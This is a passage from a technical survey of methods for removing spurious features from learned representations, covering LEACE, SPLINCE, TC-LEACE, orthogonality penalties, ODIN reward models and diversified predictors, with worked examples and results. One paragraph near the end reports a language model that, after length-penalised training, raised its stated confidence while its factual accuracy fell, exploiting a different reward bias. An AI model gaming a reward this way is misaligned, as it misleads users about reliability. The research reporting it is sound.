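The projection can lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A least-squares classifier on the original representation gives Z about half as much weight as Y. It is right on 99.6% of the examples where Y and Z agree and 81% of those where they disagree. After the projection, the best classifier is right on only 56% of the examples where they agree and 99.8% of those where they disagree.

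LEACE gives the same result here because, in two dimensions, every nonzero linear map that removes (ρ, 1) keeps only h₁ − ρh₂, up to scale.

Iterative nullspace projection does worse. With the same numbers, a least-squares classifier for Z has weights proportional to (0.51, 1). After this direction is projected out, a linear classifier can still predict Z with about 77% accuracy, because the label can still be decoded and is correlated with Z. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, along with the information about the label.

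### Probes that learn the label

A probe is a classifier trained to detect an attribute in a representation. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use the label even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

They assume that h consists of core features and the attribute's own features, and that the attribute's own features alone predict Z without error. The probe maximizes its smallest margin over the training examples, as logistic regression does in the limit of long training on such data. A clean probe would use only the attribute's own features. But if the core features point to the right value of Z for the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary, giving the core features a small weight moves those examples further from the boundary. The maximum-margin probe therefore uses core features, even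 if label and attribute are correlated only on those few examples.

Projecting out such a probe either mixes core and spurious features or damages only the core features, and later rounds cannot undo the damage. Each effective round also shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can erase it completely.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that had no reason to use the attribute, because all their training examples had the same value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. They then ran iterative nullspace projection on data where label and attribute agreed to varying degrees, in four tasks:

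| Task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? (MNLI) | Negation words such as "never" |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Does a sentence contain a number word? (synthetic) | Sentence length |

On the synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement between label and attribute, and fell sooner when agreement was higher. Whenever the two agreed more than half the time, accuracy fell to chance on MNLI and ended below 60% on both tweet tasks.

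Stopping early did not solve the problem. When label and length agreed on 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the projection. This matches the worked example, where the projection adds a dependence on Z to a coordinate that had none.

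Kumar and colleagues kept the final classifier fixed in these experiments. Refitting it might have recovered some of the accuracy lost in early rounds, but not information that was no longer in the representation.

The results also cast doubt on a common diagnostic, which removes an attribute and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used it. Here, accuracy dropped for classifiers that did not use the attribute.

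Ganin and colleagues' adversarial training also relies on a probe. Kumar and colleagues found that this method reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in MNLI, and did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious feature in the other three tasks.

### Entangled features in Waterbirds

LEACE needs no probe, but the difference of means still points partly towards the label. Finding individual neurons that respond only to the background might avoid this problem. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large general collection.

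They outlined the bird in every training picture and measured how much each of the network's 2,048 output neurons depended on pixels inside and outside the outline. Training a linear classifier on only the neurons that depended most on the bird helped somewhat. Rotating the representation at random before choosing neurons removed the benefit, so the network's own neurons separated bird from background to some extent. In DINOv2, another pretrained network, choosing neurons this way made results worse.

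The second approach was a linear autoencoder, which transforms the representation and learns to reconstruct the original from the result. It divides the transformed features into three parts. The first is trained to predict the bird, the second to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed for the reconstruction. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the first two.

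| Features used by the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 60.2% |
| The 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | 67.7% |
| The top 300 after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| The autoencoder's bird features | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of variation in those features | 81.7% |
| All neurons, with balanced backgrounds in training | 82.9% |

The last row comes from classifiers trained on part of the test set, so it estimates what a linear classifier could achieve. The autoencoder came close to that estimate without any new pictures.

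Darbinyan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on data in which they repeated pictures from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common. This probably explains much of its success. In the worked example, balancing the groups makes ρ zero, so the difference of attribute means points along (0, 1) and removing it leaves the label intact. But balancing requires mismatched examples, and the 56 waterbirds on land have to be repeated until they make up a quarter of the data.

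### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, respond to the loss of label information by adding a second constraint to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), finds the linear map P that changes the representation least while satisfying

PΣ_hz = 0 and PΣ_hy = Σ_hy.

The first constraint guards the attribute, and the second preserves the covariance between h and the label. The solution is

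P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

W whitens the data as before. The columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the whitened covariance with Z. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with Y and the directions orthogonal to both covariances. SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE but projects onto a different subspace, which contains the covariance with the label.

In the worked example, the covariance with the label is (1, ρ), and SPLINCE gives

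Ph = (1, ρ) · (h₁ − ρh₂)/(1 − ρ²).

This is the same quantity as before, divided by 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, dividing makes the quantity 5.3 times as large but increases the noise by the same factor, so the best classifier is still right on only 56% of the examples where label and attribute agree. At ρ = 1, the covariances with Y and Z are identical, so no map can satisfy both constraints.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only if the classifier is not refitted or is refitted with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty makes a weak signal hard to use, because the classifier would need a large weight to amplify it. SPLINCE amplifies the signal in advance, which probably explains its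 advantage.

They tested this on biographies, with the label being whether the person was a professor and the attribute being gender. When label and gender agreed in 90% of the training data, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared norm of the covariance with the label. When the correlation was strong, classifiers refitted with regularization had higher average and worst-group accuracy after SPLINCE than after LEACE on test data without the correlation. The difference disappeared when regularization was very weak. With all 28 professions, whose link with gender is probably weaker, refitted classifiers scored 81.6% after either method, about the same as with no projection.

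The second set of tests used Llama language models without refitting. Holstege and colleagues gave the models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for stereotype (plumbers are stereotypically men) and one for factual gender (a waitress is a woman). They aimed to remove the influence of stereotype and keep that of factual gender. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" were multiplied when a score rose by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

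| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Fact | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the influence of facts. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised the influence of facts well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better than LEACE. In another test, where a model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy fell as they applied SPLINCE to more layers.

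### Leakage within label classes

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that even when a collection of biographies is linearly guarded for gender as a whole, a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses. They show that if label and attribute are correlated, a representation that keeps a linear label signal cannot be guarded both overall and within each label class.

To prove this, suppose a linear score averages g when Y = +1 and −g when Y = −1, whatever the value of Z. In the notation of the worked example, it then averages ρg when Z = +1 and −ρg when Z = −1. Overall guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so either ρ or g must be zero. A score that carries information about a correlated label must therefore also depend on Z in a way that cancels the difference, as the term −ρZ does in the worked example. The same conflict applies to SPLINCE, because it also imposes overall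 guardedness.

He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which uses the LEACE formula to remove the differences between attribute means within each label class and no longer requires the overall means to be equal. It is a linear counterpart of matching features within each label class.

In the worked example, the difference within each class points along (0, 1). When ρ is below 1, removing this direction leaves Y plus noise and preserves the full label signal. At ρ = 1, each class contains only one value of Z, so there is no difference to measure.

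He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They wanted to share the representations without revealing patients' treatment, but the tube is also a known shortcut for networks that detect pneumothorax. All figures in the table are AUROC.

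| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| The same, patients with pneumothorax and a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| The same, patients with pneumothorax but no tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect the tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
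| Detect the tube within a diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The second and third rows compare these patients with people who had neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. Before the projection, a pneumothorax was easier to detect when the patient had a tube. After LEACE, it was much harder to detect in those patients, so the tube had become evidence against the diagnosis. TC-LEACE mostly avoided this reversal. It also did better than LEACE on patients without a tube, so its advantage does not come only from keeping the shortcut.

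On images not used for fitting, TC-LEACE did not hide the tube better than LEACE. Each training set had only about 100 images that showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the methods to the same images they were going to share, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting the tube within the two diagnoses was 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. The exact guarantee thus holds for the data used in fitting, but it is less reliable on other data when a group is small. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube after either method.

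On CelebA, TC-LEACE reduced the loss of label information mainly for the most strongly correlated third of the label–attribute pairs. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Fitting within label classes does not always protect the label either. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on a single class when they removed race from a network that predicts the sentiment of tweets, then refitted the last layer:

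| Positive tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Racial gap before | Racial gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gap is the difference between the two groups of authors in how often the network recognized a sentiment correctly. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because race helps predict sentiment in the lower rows. But a network that ignored race should reach about 75%, as the network did when race and sentiment were unrelated. The lower figures suggest that the projection also removed information about sentiment. The network had learned its features from the correlated data, so it may have represented race and sentiment along overlapping directions.

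### Projection during training

A projection fitted to a finished network stops working if training continues, because the network can learn to represent the attribute along other directions. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by refitting LEACE every five passes through the data. It fits a separate projection for each label value and uses an initial prediction of the label to choose between them.

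Eid and colleagues trained a network to recognize smiling faces in CelebA while hiding gender from whoever receives the representation. It recognized smiles with 86.2% accuracy, and a neural network trained to recover gender from the representation was right 54.8% of the time. Guessing gender from the true smile label alone would be right 58.0% of the time. However, gender recovery was only about 56.9% accurate for a network with no privacy mechanism, so there was little leakage to remove by this measure. He and colleagues point out that a result below the label-only figure does not rule out leakage within label classes. Eid and colleagues also used adversarial training and a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy, so the improvement may not all come from the projection.

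Casademunt and colleagues (2025) use projection to control what a language model learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, projects directions that represent unwanted concepts out of the model's internal activations during fine-tuning, so the model cannot reduce its training loss by using those directions at the layers where the projection applies. The model may still learn the unwanted behaviour through other directions, as in the case that Eid and colleagues describe. The choice of directions also matters, because a direction estimated from data in which wanted and unwanted concepts occur together can contain some of both.

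## Orthogonality penalties during training

Orthogonality penalties add a term to the training loss so that the network separates core and spurious features as it learns them, whereas linear projection edits a representation that has already been learned. Methods described as "orthogonal" enforce different kinds of separation, so the effect of a penalty depends on what its term measures.

### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

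Two vectors u and v are orthogonal if u·v = 0. Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, and independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities of the other.

Independent variables with finite variances are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be completely dependent. For example, if A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then A and A·A² = A³ both have mean 0, so A and A² have zero covariance. A penalty on their correlation would be zero, even though A determines A² exactly.

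Orthogonal weight vectors u and v can still give correlated scores, because the covariance of u·h and v·h is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. In the worked example for linear projection, where h = (Y, Z) plus noise, the two axes are at right angles but the scores along them have covariance ρ. Conversely, Y and Z − ρY are uncorrelated, but their weight vectors (1, 0) and (−ρ, 1) are about 132° apart when ρ = 0.9.

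When the label and the spurious feature are correlated, independence within each label value is the more suitable goal, as it was for distribution matching.

### Two branches

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, give core and spurious features separate branches. Their task is to recognize sentiment from a speaker's words, voice and face, where a network might learn to treat every smile as a sign of approval. For each of the three kinds of input, an encoder turns the input x into a core vector c and a spurious vector s, and only the core vectors reach the classifier. The loss is

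L = L_pred + Σ (λ₁R_inv + λ₂R_dec + λ₃R_rec),

summed over the kinds of input. R_rec is the error of a decoder that rebuilds x from c and s together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away. R_inv measures how much c changes when different amounts of random noise are added to x. These noise levels stand in for environments. R_dec keeps the branches apart. For a batch of N examples with standardized vectors, let Cᵢⱼ = cᵢ·sⱼ. Then

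R_dec = √(Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ² + α² Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²),

where α is between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to pairs of vectors from different examples.

Mai and Han use R_dec as a substitute for mutual information, which is hard to compute, and describe orthogonality as a necessary condition for independence. Independence requires zero correlation between individual features. But C has a row and a column for each example, so it compares whole vectors instead of measuring how features vary together across the batch. Suppose z = ±1 indicates whether a smile is present, and the encoder outputs c = z·(1, 1, −1, −1) and s = z·(1, −1, 1, −1). Every entry of C is zero, although both branches encode the smile. If the entries of c and s were instead independent random signs, their dot product would usually be nonzero, making the penalty positive.

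R_dec also does not determine which branch encodes smiling. If smiling predicts sentiment in the training data, L_pred favours encoding it in the core branch. Adding noise to the input does not change how often smiling speakers approve, so the simulated environments all contain the same spurious correlation. Mai and Han acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the complexity of real shifts.

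The method nevertheless did well on CMU-MOSI, a set of video clips labelled for sentiment. On a version with a shifted test distribution, it classified clips as positive or negative with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for the best of the other methods. On a seven-point scale, it scored 48.5%, compared with 42.9%. On the ordinary version, removing R_dec lowered two-way accuracy from 89.6% to 86.9%, close to the 85.8% of a network with no separation. Mai and Han report this last comparison only for ordinary test data, so it is weak evidence that R_dec removes spurious features.

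Labels for the spurious features would settle what each branch should contain. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, use them to train one encoder per known attribute, each producing a vector bⱼ. They first train the main network with these vectors added to its own representation h, then drop the addition and fine-tune with the penalty

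Σⱼ (∇ₕL · lⱼ)², where lⱼ = bⱼ − (h·bⱼ/‖h‖²)h.

The vector lⱼ is the component of bⱼ orthogonal to h. The penalty makes the classification loss less sensitive to small movements of h in that direction. Dwivedi and colleagues report gains in worst-group accuracy of up to 8%. In one test, the label is gender and the attributes are lipstick and heavy make-up, so an encoder trained to detect lipstick probably also learns much about gender. Subtracting bⱼ's component along one image's h does not reliably remove the gender information, so the penalty may also suppress some useful features.

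### A penalty on the cosine

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, test a penalty on the angle between the label and the attribute. Let d_Y be the average representation of examples with Y = +1 minus the average for Y = −1, and define d_Z in the same way for the attribute. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

L_orth = (d_Y·d_Z)² / (‖d_Y‖²‖d_Z‖²).

It is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel.

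One can test this penalty on features that are already perfectly separated. Let the label and attribute be balanced with correlation ρ, and let h = (Y, Z). Examples with Y = +1 have an average Z of ρ, so d_Y = 2(1, ρ). Likewise, d_Z = 2(ρ, 1). The cosine is therefore

2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

| ρ | Examples where Y and Z agree | Cosine for h = (Y, Z) | Penalty for h = (Y, Z) | Penalty for h = Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
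| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.9 the penalty is close to its maximum, even though each feature has its own axis. The penalty is slightly higher for a representation that drops the spurious feature entirely. The averages for the two values of Z still differ, because most examples with Z = +1 also have Y = +1, and this difference can only lie along the label direction.

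The representations that bring the penalty to zero are worse than either. Suppose the network represents Y and Z along two directions of equal strength. At ρ = 0.9, d_Y and d_Z are orthogonal only if those two directions are about 174° apart, so they almost cancel when Y and Z agree. If each feature contributes a vector of length 1, the sum has length 0.11 for the 95% of examples where they agree and 2.0 for the rest. The classification loss opposes this cancellation, but a strong penalty pushes the network towards cancelling most of the label's signal in most of its training data.

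Deng and colleagues recognize that the pooled attribute direction reflects the mix of classes, and that minimizing the cosine may suppress useful information about the label. They use the squared cosine mainly as a diagnostic. It sometimes rose towards 1 when another penalty had nearly eliminated the attribute differences within each class, as the calculation predicts for a network that keeps only the core feature.

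### Comparing means within each class

The problem disappears if one computes each direction from examples that differ only in the label or only in the attribute. In h = (Y, Z), the difference between attribute means is (0, 2) among examples with the same label, and the difference between label means is (2, 0) among examples with the same attribute value. These differences are orthogonal for any ρ below 1. Both directions need this correction, because correcting only the attribute direction leaves its cosine with the pooled label direction at 0.67 when ρ = 0.9.

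These comparisons need examples from all four groups, so neither is possible at ρ = 1.

The main penalty in *BiasFlow* compares means within each class, but it measures distance instead of an angle:

L_within = (1/C) Σ_y ‖μ(y, Z = +1) − μ(y, Z = −1)‖² / k,

where C is the number of classes, k is the number of features and μ is the average representation of a group. It is zero for a representation that keeps only Y and positive for h = (Y, Z), so it favours removing the spurious feature over giving it a separate axis. It is a training-time counterpart of TC-LEACE, which removes the same differences after training, and it equals maximum mean discrepancy within each class with the kernel a·b, up to a constant. As with LEACE, a nonlinear classifier may still be able to tell the groups apart.

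The penalty can shrink without the model relying any less on the attribute. Halving every feature divides the penalty by four, and doubling the classifier's weights then restores the original predictions. Small groups also make the penalty hard to estimate accurately. When a batch contains fewer than two examples from a group, Deng and colleagues substitute a stored average from earlier batches. With their batch size of 128, a random batch from Waterbirds would have fewer than two waterbirds on land about 56% of the time.

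They compared the penalties on CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. A third version penalized the share of the features' total variance that lies along the pooled attribute direction. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of the training methods they combined with the penalties. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network, and DebiAN uses a second network to look for unknown biases.

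| Training method | No penalty | Squared cosine | Variance along attribute direction | Distance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.3% | 37.8% | 39.5% | 61.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 50.9% | 62.8% | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 79.6% | 78.3% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 77.2% |

The cosine penalty helped only Learning from Failure. The variance penalty greatly reduced accuracy in the last two rows, as expected if the pooled attribute direction contains information about the label.

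These figures come from one training run each and probably exaggerate the within-class penalty's advantage. Over three runs, with the final model chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, that penalty raised ERM from 43.9% to 54.6%, but Learning from Failure only from 58.7% to 61.7% and DebiAN from 64.4% to 65.4%. Deng and colleagues do not report similar repeated runs for the cosine penalty.

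The within-class penalty also uses attribute labels, which ERM does not. Group DRO, which targets the worst group, needs the same labels, so it is a fairer comparison. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 88.0% on CelebA and from 88.8% to 89.9% on Waterbirds. The gain was much larger on UrbanCars (74.1% to 87.5%), where both the background and a nearby object are spurious.

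Because worst-group accuracy does not show whether training changed the representation or only the classifier, Deng and colleagues froze the CelebA networks and trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as ERM's 40.0%. The network trained with the penalty reached 64.1%, so its new classifier relied less on gender or had better hair features available. A linear classifier could still recover gender from that network's frozen features with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. Accuracy in detecting lipstick, which correlates strongly with gender, fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, so the penalty also removed information that another task might need.

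Most of the benefit disappeared when the whole network continued training without the penalty. After 30 more passes through the biased data, group DRO scored 44.4% with the earlier penalty and 42.6% without it. Networks prepared for last-layer retraining kept more of the benefit, scoring 63.5% with the earlier penalty and 43.7% without it, but the standard deviation was 12.7 points.

### Dividing one classifier by another

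Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, define separation without angles. They call two variables Z₁ and Z₂ orthogonal if together they determine the input, the input determines both of them, and they are independent given the label. Their method takes a principal classifier w₁, which predicts the label from Z₁ alone, and a full classifier w_x, which uses the whole input. It combines them into an orthogonal classifier w₂, which uses only Z₂:

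w₂(x)ᵢ ∝ P(Y = i) · w_x(x)ᵢ / w₁(x)ᵢ,

where w(x)ᵢ is the probability that a classifier assigns to label i.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Because Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given the label, the evidence from the whole input is the product of the evidence from each. Dividing by the evidence from Z₁ leaves the evidence from Z₂. For two equally common labels, this means dividing w_x's odds by w₁'s odds.

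In the two-bit model, suppose Z₁ is the colour, which disagrees with the label 15% of the time in the pooled training data. For an image whose digit indicates +1 and whose colour indicates −1, the full classifier gives +1 odds of 0.1125 to 0.2125, or 0.53. Colour alone gives odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.18. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, which is the correct prediction from the digit alone. This method needs no environments and works even if the strength of the colour correlation never varies, but it must be given a classifier that uses only colour.

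It also requires the full classifier to have learned the digit. If w_x follows only colour, the two odds are equal and the orthogonal classifier can only guess. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias can cause this. The probabilities must also be accurate. A network that fits every Waterbirds training picture with near certainty may be just as confident in its mistakes on new pictures, and dividing by the background's odds of 19 to 1 would not reverse those mistakes. When colour and label agree in every example, w₁ assigns a probability of zero to one label, and the formula can require dividing zero by zero. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every input is possible under every label.

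An alternative is to train a new classifier and weight each example by P(Y = y)/w₁(x)_y. In the two-bit model, images where colour agrees with the label get a weight of 0.59 and exceptions get 3.3. If only 1% of images were exceptions, each would get a weight of 50, and a few images would dominate training. Xu and colleagues found that this alternative's test loss rose sharply as the principal variable became more strongly related to the label, while the division method's stayed stable.

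They tested the division method on three kinds of problem:

- **Fairness.** The principal classifier was simply the frequency of each label for each value of a sensitive attribute. On a German credit dataset with age as the attribute, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.4%, while a measure of unequal error rates fell from 0.33 to 0.18. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the attribute, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6% and the measure from 0.20 to 0.12. An adversarial method did better there, with 84.0% and 0.07.
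- **Domain adaptation.** Dividing out a classifier that predicts the environment from the label alone stops domain-adversarial training from penalizing differences in label shares. With unequal label shares, it improved an existing method on all seven pairs of datasets, for example from 79.0% to 88.0% when moving from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. The target labels were the model's own guesses.
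- **Image editing.** The task was to change the colour of a digit and leave its background alone. A standard method preserved the background in 14.3% of images. The orthogonal classifier raised this to between 91.1% and 98.0% when w₁ came from methods for learning invariant predictors, and to 100% when w₁ came from data in which only the digit's colour differed.

The image-editing results show that invariant learning can produce the principal classifier, but Xu and colleagues built environments in which only the intended feature had a stable link with the label.

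### ODIN: separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, applied orthogonality to reward models, where response length is a common spurious feature. Their reward model has two linear heads on a shared representation. One gives a quality reward r_Q with weights W_Q, and the other a length reward r_L with weights W_L. The model learns people's preferences from the sum r_Q + r_L, and two further terms separate the heads:

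L_length = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)
L_orth = |W_Q·W_L|.

The first term trains r_L to correlate with length and r_Q not to. The second trains the weight vectors to be orthogonal. Setting W_Q to zero would make r_Q uncorrelated with length and the vectors orthogonal, so Chen and colleagues fix the scale of the weights. They then discard the length head and train the language model on r_Q.

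Training started from Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used about 22,000 comparisons between responses. People had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
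| Length term only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Both terms | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The length term accounts for nearly all of the decorrelation between the two rewards. This is understandable, because orthogonal weights make two rewards uncorrelated only if the features have a suitable covariance. Chen and colleagues report that the orthogonality term nevertheless led to better language models.

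Even with a near-zero correlation between reward and length, the reward model still usually scored the longer response in a pair higher. The last two columns imply that the model with both terms did so in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Not all of this is bias, because some longer responses are better. But the correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas each pair answers the same prompt, so a tendency to score longer responses higher within prompts can remain if differences between prompts offset it.

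Removing the pooled correlation can also overcorrect. If quality and length are standardized and have correlation ρ, a linear score that uses both and is uncorrelated with length must be proportional to quality − ρ·length. Such a score would prefer the shorter of two equally good responses, the same reversal that LEACE produced in the worked example.

Chen and colleagues compared the resulting language models at similar response lengths because GPT-4, the judge, might favour long answers. With two reinforcement-learning algorithms, ODIN gave better results than an ordinary reward model at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty and reward clipping. Eight students who rated responses to 60 prompts in each comparison also preferred the models trained with ODIN. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

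Later work has questioned whether a low correlation with length is good evidence of success. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a related penalty that, at high weights, kept lowering the measured bias while the reward model became much less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that corrects rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, the method lowered the average size of the pooled correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. Within prompts, however, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than before.

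Removing one bias can also lead a language model to exploit another. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length, its average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The experiment used a direct penalty rather than ODIN, so it does not show that ODIN has the same side effect. But Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to rule it out. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses.

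## Training predictors to disagree

Most of the methods described so far require someone to label either the environments or the spurious feature. Another approach requires neither. It trains several predictors that all fit the training data but rely on different features, then uses a small amount of extra information to choose one. For example, if one predictor of cows and camels uses the animal and another uses the background, a single labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them.

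Training the same network several times from different random starting points does not produce such a set, because simplicity bias leads every copy to learn the same feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, showed this with collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training data, each image predicted the label equally well. All 32 networks they trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit.

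### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues add a penalty when two predictors respond to the same changes in their input. The predictors g₁, …, gₙ can share a representation h = Φ(x), with a separate small network for each on top. Training minimizes

Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ),

where Rᵢ is the training loss of predictor i, and ∇gᵢ(hₖ) is the gradient of its highest class score with respect to the representation of training example k. If one predictor uses only the first coordinate of h and another only the second, their gradients are orthogonal and the pair adds nothing to the penalty. The predictors still agree on the training examples, but their outputs move apart as inputs become less like those examples. The method needs no unlabelled data.

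The table shows accuracy on collages in which only one of the four images is informative. Each figure is for the best predictor in the set. The last row comes from networks trained on such collages, so it estimates what this kind of network can achieve.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 predictors | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
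| Gradient penalty, 96 predictors | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One informative image in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The gains on real photographs were small. In a test of recognizing activities in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 predictors improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two simpler penalties that do not compare predictors reached 67.0%. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best predictor improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues picked the best predictor using test data, so these figures are an upper limit on what a user could expect.

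The method may also require small inputs. When *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) doubled the width and height of the collages, none of 16 predictors learned any feature except the digit.

### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee and colleagues compare predictions instead of gradients. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled data in which the features come apart, such as pictures that include some cows on sand. It trains one network with two or more linear heads on a shared representation. The loss is

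Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(fᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L is the ordinary loss of head fᵢ on the labelled data. The other two terms use only the unlabelled data. I is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads, which is zero if the predictions are independent. The last term measures how far a head's overall mix of predictions is from an expected mix p(y), usually the mix of labels in the training data. Without this term, a head could make its predictions independent of another head's by giving every unlabelled example the same label.

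Rewarding disagreement directly would have a useless solution, because a head could output the opposite of the other head's prediction while using the same feature. Mutual information excludes this. If two heads each predict both labels equally often and agree on a fraction a of the examples, then

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

This is 0 when they agree half the time, but 1 bit both when they always agree and when they never do.

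Lee and colleagues choose a head by finding the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, asking a person to label a few, and keeping the most accurate head. They used 16 labels in most experiments, though one was enough for pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at which parts of a training picture affect each one.

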